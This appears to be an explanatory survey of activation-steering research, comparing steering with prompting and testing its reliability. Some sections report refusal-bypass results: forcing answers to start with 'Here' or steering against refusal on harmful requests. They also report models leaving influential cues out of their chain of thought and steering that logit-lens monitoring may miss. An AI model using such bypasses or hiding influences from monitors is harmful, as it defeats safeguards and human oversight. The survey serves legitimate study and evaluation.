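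The first word of an answer can by itself have a large effect on the rest. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, made models begin their answers to 572 harmful requests with "Here". They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases. This probably overstates compliance, since an answer can begin with "Here's" and still withhold the harmful details.

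| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

So for an ordinary chat model, a brief edit could change refusals mostly by changing the first word. The model in the last row is an exception. It had latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal states. It resisted "Here" completely, but steering still worked on it.

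The first word is a less likely explanation for the formatting results, since an opening like "Let's" or "To solve" is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be in a box. The opening could still set a general style that lasts to the end.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to act on only a few prompt tokens, learning the strength together with the direction. They attribute the vectors' effect mainly to changes in the cached keys and values. These vectors outperformed vectors applied to the whole text on AxBench. Steering a few tokens can therefore work well even when the goal is to make a topic appear in the answer, not just to change its opening.

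### Can any prompt produce a steered state?

In the reverse direction, Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, no prompt would produce a given steered state without steering.

They assume that:

- the network's activation functions are real-analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point (GELU and tanh qualify);
- the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps;
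- steering adds the same vector at every token;
- the vector is a difference of means over at least two texts on each side, with texts of varying length and no position at which all the texts in a set have the same token.

Chat prompts do not satisfy the last condition, because they all begin with the same marker tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof requires only one example of weights for which the two states differ.

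To see how it works, fix a steered prompt and a candidate prompt, and let

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h'(\Theta) - (h(\Theta) + v(\Theta)) \rVert^2,$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights, $h'$ is the candidate's natural state and $h + v$ is the steered state. The vector $v$ depends on the weights too, because the model computes the states from which it comes. Under the assumptions, $g$ is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw almost surely misses. So it is enough to find one choice of weights for which $g$ is positive. Mishra and colleagues construct one, mostly by switching off the layers and choosing suitable embeddings. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, and countably many events of probability zero still have probability zero together. For trained models, they rely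 on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) that a finite number of gradient steps preserves this kind of property.

An experimenter can force a match by setting $v$ to the exact difference between two prompts' states, but Mishra and colleagues show that the states almost surely differ again at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues' summary that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour goes further than their proof, which concerns only exact equality between states. Exact equality can fail even when very close matches exist. For example, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction of two whole numbers, but there are such fractions arbitrarily close to it. Prompts of limited length are finite in number, so there are gaps between their states, but the theorem does not establish how wide those gaps are. Different states also need not produce different behaviour.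 Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state, and this applies even to prompts as similar as "Be polite" and "Please be polite".

Their experiments look at distances in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They steered each model against refusal and towards an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They then used an algorithm called SipIt to try to recover the prompts from the states. At each position, SipIt tests every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one that matches. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token on all the steered ones. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead mostly gave back the original prompt, which the model answered as it would without steering.

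This evidence is weaker than it looks. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the search there covers at most one state per token in the vocabulary. The steered state matches none of these unless the steering vector happens to equal the difference between two of them. The algorithm is also limited to prompts of the same length as the original, which excludes adding an instruction, the most obvious way to imitate steering.

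In a second experiment, Mishra and colleagues used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, much as it did under steering, but its states were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other models, the distances rose only slightly or stayed about the same. Many-example prompts and steering thus seem to produce similar behaviour in different ways, though some other prompt might bring the states closer to the steered ones.

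### Why the two theorems are compatible

Zhu and Zhu find a displacement that reproduces a prompt's effect on one head's output for one query. Mishra and colleagues show that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state. Both results can hold because a head's output is an average with far fewer numbers than a state, so many different states can produce the same output. In the numerical case above, both runs gave 4.5, although the last input token's state was $(0, 0, 2)$ in one and $(1.10, 0, 6)$ in the other.

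Neither theorem establishes whether the answers agree. Even if one head matches, the rest of the model can still differ, and different states can produce the same answer. Mishra and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility by showing Llama 3.2 1B a steered answer and telling it to copy the text. It copied the answer word for word, but its states did not match those of the steered run.

They also argue that success with steering does not prove that a prompt could produce the same harmful behaviour. This is sensible advice for anyone assessing a model that the public can reach only through text. The best support for it comes from the adversarially trained Llama in the table. Steering broke that model in 91% of cases, while "Here" never did. The theorem adds little support, because a prompt can be dangerous without recreating the steered state.

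### Learning to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte have the most direct experimental evidence on how close steering can get to a prompt's states. Their Prompt Steering Replacement method, introduced earlier, learns a separate strength for each token. To make the training data, they let the model write an answer under an instruction and compute the prompt-induced displacement at every token of that answer.

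They then train the edit to reproduce these displacements. Attention gives a reason to expect a token's state to determine the right strength. How much a token takes in from the prompt depends on its query, which the model computes from the token's state. For the same reason, a displacement that matches the effect of an added word for one query fails to match it for others.

For each persona, Heyman and Vandeputte sampled 1,000 answers with instructions to adopt it. They kept only the coherent answers that showed the trait. The edit is therefore based on cases where prompting worked, so it can in principle do better than the prompt does on average. The table extends the earlier comparison of trait scores at equal coherence to more methods and models.

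| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Learned strengths, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned strengths, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

With steering at one layer, learned strengths improved results by 9 to 25 points over a trained constant vector, but with steering at all layers the difference ranged from −3 to +5 points.

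Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely the edited states matched the prompted ones. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, from about layer 10 onwards, the all-layer method came closer to the prompted states than a different instruction for the same trait did. An exact match may be impossible, as Mishra and colleagues prove for constant vectors, but the remaining gap can be smaller than the difference between two wordings of an instruction. The comparison used answers that the model had already written under the prompt, so it doesn't show that the states would stay as close if the steered model wrote its own.

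The constant and the variable all-layer methods both came close to the states the prompt produced, but the vectors they learned at the same layer had low cosine similarity. Different vectors can therefore produce similar states, so a vector trained this way is a poor guide to what the prompt does at any one layer.

One version of the all-layer method is trained on the answers instead of the states. On seven of the twelve types of formatting instruction, it beat prompting by 5 to 11 percentage points in three models but trailed it by 7 in Gemma 2 9B. This comparison leaves out the other five types, which need a detail such as the number of sections. In their summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Heyman and Vandeputte say that the method handles single instructions but not yet full system prompts, so it cannot simply replace a prompt.

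Adding a vector can also work alongside a written instruction. When Heyman and Vandeputte kept the formatting instruction in the prompt and added the single-layer edit, compliance across all twelve instruction types rose from 62–86%, depending on the model, to 83–93%, while coherence fell by up to 6 points.

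## How reliable are these shifts as a means of control?

People usually build a steering vector on one set of prompts and then use it on others. The vector may have worked only because of something specific to the original prompts, such as which letter stood for which answer, and scores on those prompts would not show this. To check for this, several studies have kept a vector fixed and changed the prompts.

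### Relabelling the answers

NormBank is a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* turned it into multiple-choice questions, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The study built difference-of-means vectors from the model's state just before the answer, for example from taboo towards expected. Adding that vector shifted the model's preference from A towards C. This could mean that the model judged the behaviour more acceptable, or only that it preferred the letter C.

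To find out whether the vector acts on the letters or on their meanings, they changed what the letters stood for and kept the vector the same. In an invented example about answering a phone call in a library, the logits without steering are 2 for the letter that means "taboo", 1 for "normal" and 0 for "expected". One vector might add 2 to "expected" and subtract 2 from "taboo", whichever letters they have. Another might add 2 to C and subtract 2 from A, whatever those letters mean.

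| Labels | No steering | Vector that acts on meanings | Vector that acts on letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taboo, B normal, C expected | A (taboo) | C (expected) | C (expected) |
| A expected, B taboo, C normal | B (taboo) | A (expected) | C (normal) |

These vectors were indistinguishable with the original labels, but with the new labels the second vector makes the model choose "normal" and lowers the logit of the answer it was supposed to promote.

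The real vectors behaved more like the second one. The table shows average changes in log-probability margins across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| A / B / C stand for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
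| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors did carry some of the meaning. If they had acted only on letters, raising one as much as they lowered another and leaving the third alone, the two labellings that move all three answers would have given about −1.5 in the last column. They averaged −0.65. The three labellings that swap two answers would have averaged zero, but they averaged 0.92.

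Vectors built with C as the target also favoured Z or 3 when the options were X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, though less strongly, so the effect was not tied to the letter C. The label's place in its sequence mattered more than the row where the option appeared. In this wider set of tests, Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed the label more than the meaning, while Qwen followed the meaning more.

The bias towards a label comes from recording the states just before the answer, when the model has already processed the options. When the experimenters built the vectors from the end of the scenario, before the options, the label effect on the probability margin fell from 0.218 to 0.004. The bias also depended on depth. Halfway through the network, the shift towards the meaning was slightly larger than the shift towards the label, but at three quarters of the depth the shift towards the label was clearly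 larger. This fits the finding of Wu, Wang and colleagues that steering at the last layer works mostly by changing the logits directly.

About 15% of the vectors' squared length accounted for 96% of the label effect. Removing that part did not make the vectors follow the meaning any better, so removing the label effect is not enough to make a vector useful.

The label effect also varied by task. It was larger than the meaning effect on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, but smaller on Social Chemistry 101, where it judges whether actions are bad, ok or good. The experimenters steered middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 and later layers for the other two datasets, so the choice of layer may explain the difference.

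Multiple-choice scores can also fail to predict what a model will write. The same study steered Llama 2 with the vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues and had three language models judge its answers to open questions. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in open answers (−0.13, with an interval that includes zero). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48 but made open answers more sycophantic (+1.11 on the judges' scale). Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice test had also shown a slight drop for sycophancy, so it may have understated the vector's effect.

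### New wordings

A vector for finding opposites should work whether the prompt reads "The opposite of hot is" or "What is the antonym of hot?" Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this on twelve simple tasks, each with eight wordings, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference between the average states after fifteen correct worked examples and after fifteen incorrect ones. Testing each wording's vector on the other seven gives 56 pairs per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

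Most vectors worked about as well with new wordings. These are the accuracies for some of the tasks in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Capital cities | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

The large drop for translation came from a few wordings that produced weak vectors. In general, a vector's accuracy on its own wording predicted its accuracy on other wordings well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. The cosine similarity between the two wordings' vectors predicted almost nothing, explaining at most another 1.1% of the variation once the task was known.

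The figures probably overstate how much the vector itself transfers, because every wording names the task. A model that reads "What is the antonym of hot?" can often answer without steering, and that part of its accuracy remains whichever vector is used. Steering raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and a fairer measure of transfer would be how much of this gain carries over to new wordings. Nadaf also reported the best accuracy over all layers and steering strengths, which a user with one fixed setting might not reach.

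Nadaf's more surprising result is that steering can produce correct answers that the logit lens rarely detects. The logit lens reads a state from an earlier layer by applying the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to it. In the base Llama model, steering produced the right capital city up to 88% of the time. Yet in unsteered runs, the right token was among the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer, and steering raised this only to 7.8%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, ten could be steered but not read with the lens, and three showed the reverse.

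Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry an instruction for computing the answer, not the answer itself, and warns that monitoring with the logit lens could miss steering. The warning is reasonable, but part of the gap between the accuracy score and the lens's score is probably an artefact of the scoring. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own probabilities for the next token, so it would have shown "Paris" if the steered model had been about to write it. The accuracy score counted a correct answer anywhere in a short output, so the model may often have written something else first. In Mistral, steering did make answers readable with the lens, whose score for the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8% with one wording.

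### New settings

A steering vector's effect can depend more on the setting where someone uses it than on the one where they built it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They steered the models to mention the cue in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This matters for safety because people monitoring a model's reasoning can't see an influence the model leaves out.

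Steering worked reliably only in the largest of three models, Gemma 3 12B. With the professor cue, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four ways of building the vector gave similar gains on MMLU, from 24 to 28 points. One of the four vectors was trained on a sentence about considering the hints in the problem, which didn't name any cue.

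Nguyen and colleagues then moved vectors between settings. A moved vector's effect correlated strongly with that of a vector built in the new setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but weakly with its own effect in the original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Some vectors that had no effect in the setting where they were built worked in another.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the high correlations are partly inflated. Both effects in each comparison came from the same questions and the same unsteered answers, so chance variation in those answers moved both numbers together. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. Smaller samples also lower a correlation. After a correction for this, the results are compatible with a true correlation of 1, though the correction is imprecise for cues. The dataset correlation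 is also based on only 18 transfers and probably depends heavily on one case, Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, where every vector worked well.

If steering fails in some setting, building a new vector for that setting may not help. Success in one setting is also weak evidence that steering will work in another.

The averages also don't show that steering changed answers in both directions. For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, the table shows how many answers began to mention the cue under steering and how many stopped.

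| Cue | Began to mention it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford professor | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| Hidden metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| Hint about the grader | 15% | 15% | +1 |
| Unethical insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |

With the grader hint, steering changed about 30% of the answers in this respect, but the net change was almost zero. An arbitrary disturbance could have had the same effect. (The net changes are calculated from unrounded figures.)

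Where steering worked, it seems to have changed what the model reported more than what influenced it. On MMLU, the share of answers that matched the cue only rose from 32% to 35%, but among those answers, the share that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. Steering also lowered accuracy by up to 7 points and raised the share of answers that looped or became incoherent by 2 to 3 points on average.

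### Long conversations

Most steering experiments end after one reply. In a conversation, the keys and values of steered tokens stay in the cache, so the model attends to them in every later reply, while the steering vector is also added to that reply's own activations.

This build-up has a limit when the vector is added at a single layer. The layers above the edit pick up the shift from earlier tokens through attention, which averages their values. If a head gives half its attention to steered tokens, it picks up about half of the shift in their values. That share can approach the whole as the conversation fills with steered replies, but it cannot exceed it. This limit does not apply to the effect of the generated text, because once a model begins to repeat itself, the repetitions become part of its input and it may continue them.

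*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered the model towards five concepts and kept the steered states in the cache throughout. A language model judged whether each reply was fluent and also expressed the concept.

| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 93% | 80% |
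| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Separate stretch and shift for each number in the state | 52% | 37% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |

When steered with the difference of means, the model got stuck repeating text. The system prompt's effect also weakened, so part of the decline may come from long conversations themselves.

Their method tries to remove whatever the vector has picked up by accident. It needs examples of several concepts. Let $\mu_t$ be the average state for the target concept and $\mu_G$ the average of all the concepts' averages. For each concept $c$, a matrix $S_c$ records how far its states spread from $\mu_G$ in each direction. The method computes

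$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{n}\sum_{c \neq t} S_c, \qquad v = P_t(\mu_t - \mu_G),$$

where $n$ is the number of other concepts and $r$ sets how strongly their spread counts against a direction. $P_t$ keeps only the part of the vector that lies along the leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions in which the target's states spread much more than the others' do.

To test whether the projection removes accidental content, Xenos and colleagues built vectors from examples, about 90% of them on one topic. Without the projection, the vector's cosine similarity with that topic's direction reached 0.85, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.543.

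The conversation test doesn't show whether the cached states or the text caused the damage, since the model could draw on both when generating later replies. Running the same steered text through the unsteered model after each turn, and continuing from the new cache, would separate the two effects. The test also covers only one model and five concepts.

*VERS* (2026) measures this more directly, though only within single long answers. It describes earlier work in which editing the state at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. Its own method edits only the states at paragraph breaks, about 3–5% of tokens, to make a reasoning model express less doubt. The effect did not fade over answers of up to 6,144 tokens. The tokens right after an edited break changed a great deal, but the edited states in the cache had very little effect on the others. Cached edits this sparse therefore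 seem harmless, at least within a single turn.

Another remedy is to edit the cache only once. Belitsky and colleagues let the model process the prompt normally, change the stored keys and values of one token at each layer, and then generate without further edits. Later tokens still attend to the changed entry. Zhu and Zhu's results with one or five steered tokens also suggest that constant steering is often unnecessary, although they did not test whole conversations.

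### Features with misleading labels

Sparse autoencoders seem convenient for steering because another language model has already labelled their features, so a user could look up the one they want. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried this with published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, repeating experiments that Anthropic had run on Claude 3 Sonnet.

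The basic result held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Strengthening the feature changed the answer to coffee.

Other labels were wrong in ways that affected steering. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature also responded to "morsel" and "morals". A feature supposedly about exposure to hazards responded to exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

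Features with the same label can also behave differently. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, were all labelled "references to coffee", but they responded to different words and had different effects on the output. More than 150 features across the model have labels that mention coffee, so a user would have to try them out to know which one to steer.

The strength was also hard to choose. At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the favourite sport the model named from baseball to soccer, without any mention of tennis in the continuation. At 2, the model wrote about tennis. Other features needed strengths of 10 or 15, and a value that works may be well outside the feature's natural range. As in other studies, middle layers worked best.

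Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and mostly show single completions, so we can't tell from them how often feature labels mislead. But the examples are enough to show that a label is a guess about what activates a feature, and that users need to test what steering the feature does.

### Can a user predict whether steering will work?

A user could stop a failing steering attempt early if the first few tokens showed whether it would succeed. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, produced 1.4 million steered answers with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They combined 150 concepts and 50 prompts with many steering strengths, and built the vectors either as a difference of means or from a trained classifier. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer is incoherent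 or ignores the prompt).

Steering with the difference of means succeeded in only 16–22% of answers, depending on the model. These rates average over every strength tried, including many that were obviously too weak or too strong, so steering at a tuned strength would do better. Steering for form, such as using emojis or writing in capitals, succeeded only about half as often as steering for tone or persona.

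To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens, then ran the unsteered model on the same text. Comparing the two runs gives the change that steering caused at each token and layer, $\tilde h - h$. One of their most informative measurements is

$$\cos(\tilde h - h,\; v),$$

which shows how closely this change still points along the steering vector $v$. A set of decision trees combined such measurements into a prediction. The first two tokens accounted for more than three quarters of the measurements' importance to the trees.

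The predictions were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. An outcome's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct and the share of its actual cases that the predictor identifies. The table gives these scores as percentages for difference-of-means steering. The simple predictor uses only the steering strength and the vector's length.

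| Model | Simple, known concepts | Full, known concepts | Simple, new concepts | Full, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.7 | 79.9 | 56.2 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68.0 | 81.0 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | 79.6 | 64.1 | 72.4 |

For concepts in the training data, much of the accuracy comes from knowing how strongly the model was steered. In Llama, using the model's states as well raised accuracy by only 1.5 points for these concepts. The gain was 8 to 17 points for new concepts.

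A simpler alternative, a linear classifier on one steered state, did about as well on known concepts when Fan and colleagues picked the best layer and token for it. On new concepts it lost 9 to 13 points, and the best layer and token differed between models and methods.

The predictor identified failures better than successes. It caught 87–93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20–37% of successful ones for under-steered. Predictions for the classifier-based vectors were somewhat worse, at 68–74 on known concepts and 65–69 on new ones. In Qwen, a predictor trained on one steering method kept some of its accuracy on the other after Fan and colleagues removed strength and vector length from its inputs.

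The predictor is accurate enough to help choose a steering strength. Fan and colleagues ranked the possible strengths by predicted success and generated full answers only for the top 20, stopping at the first that worked. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. But a judge still had to read the full answers, and the predictor's macro-F1 of about 70 on new concepts was too low for it to replace that check in a safety application.

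### What steering has in its favour

Steering needs no retraining, and a user can turn it up, down or off while the model runs, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out. It can also avoid a problem with training a model to reason more openly. Nguyen and colleagues note that optimising the reasoning, or only the final answers, can teach the model to hide relevant information from its reasoning.

Activation steering also beats prompting on some behaviours. Xenos and colleagues compared their method with a short instruction in three models. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the other scores from 0 to 100.

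| Method | Truthful and informative answers | AxBench concepts | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Their method | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

In all three models, prompting did better than the paper's method on AxBench and worse on the other three tests. Bas and Novak found a similar pattern, with steering doing relatively well on dispositions and badly on specific content. For truthfulness, however, the instruction made Gemma perform worse than it did with no instruction at all.

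As in Zhu and Zhu's comparison, the experimenters tuned the steering but not the prompt. A carefully written prompt might have closed some of the smaller gaps, such as the one for personality traits in Qwen3-8B, where steering scored 86.3 and prompting 85.8.

### Tests before use

A user who wants to rely on a steering vector should keep its direction, layer and strength fixed and run at least these tests:

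- Change which letter or word stands for each answer, and check that the effect follows the meaning. If the model will write freely in use, judge free answers as well, since the two kinds of test can disagree.
- Try new wordings and the actual setting of use, including some prompts that do not name the task. Measure the gain over the unsteered model, because total accuracy includes what the model could already do.
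- Count how many individual answers moved in the intended direction and how many moved the other way. If the vector is meant to replace a prompt, compare the two question by question.
- Measure abilities unrelated to the target, along with fluency and relevance. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces the loss of ability under one kind of steering, which edits attention queries, to tokens attending to different parts of the text. Tasks that depend on finding a detail in a long passage are therefore worth including.
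- Hold conversations of the length expected in use, with the steered states left in the cache. Score the last replies separately, since an average over the conversation can hide a late collapse.
- Compare the vector with a good prompt on all of these tests, and spend as much effort on the prompt's wording as on the vector's strength. A vector that beats only the unsteered model has not yet shown that anyone needs it.
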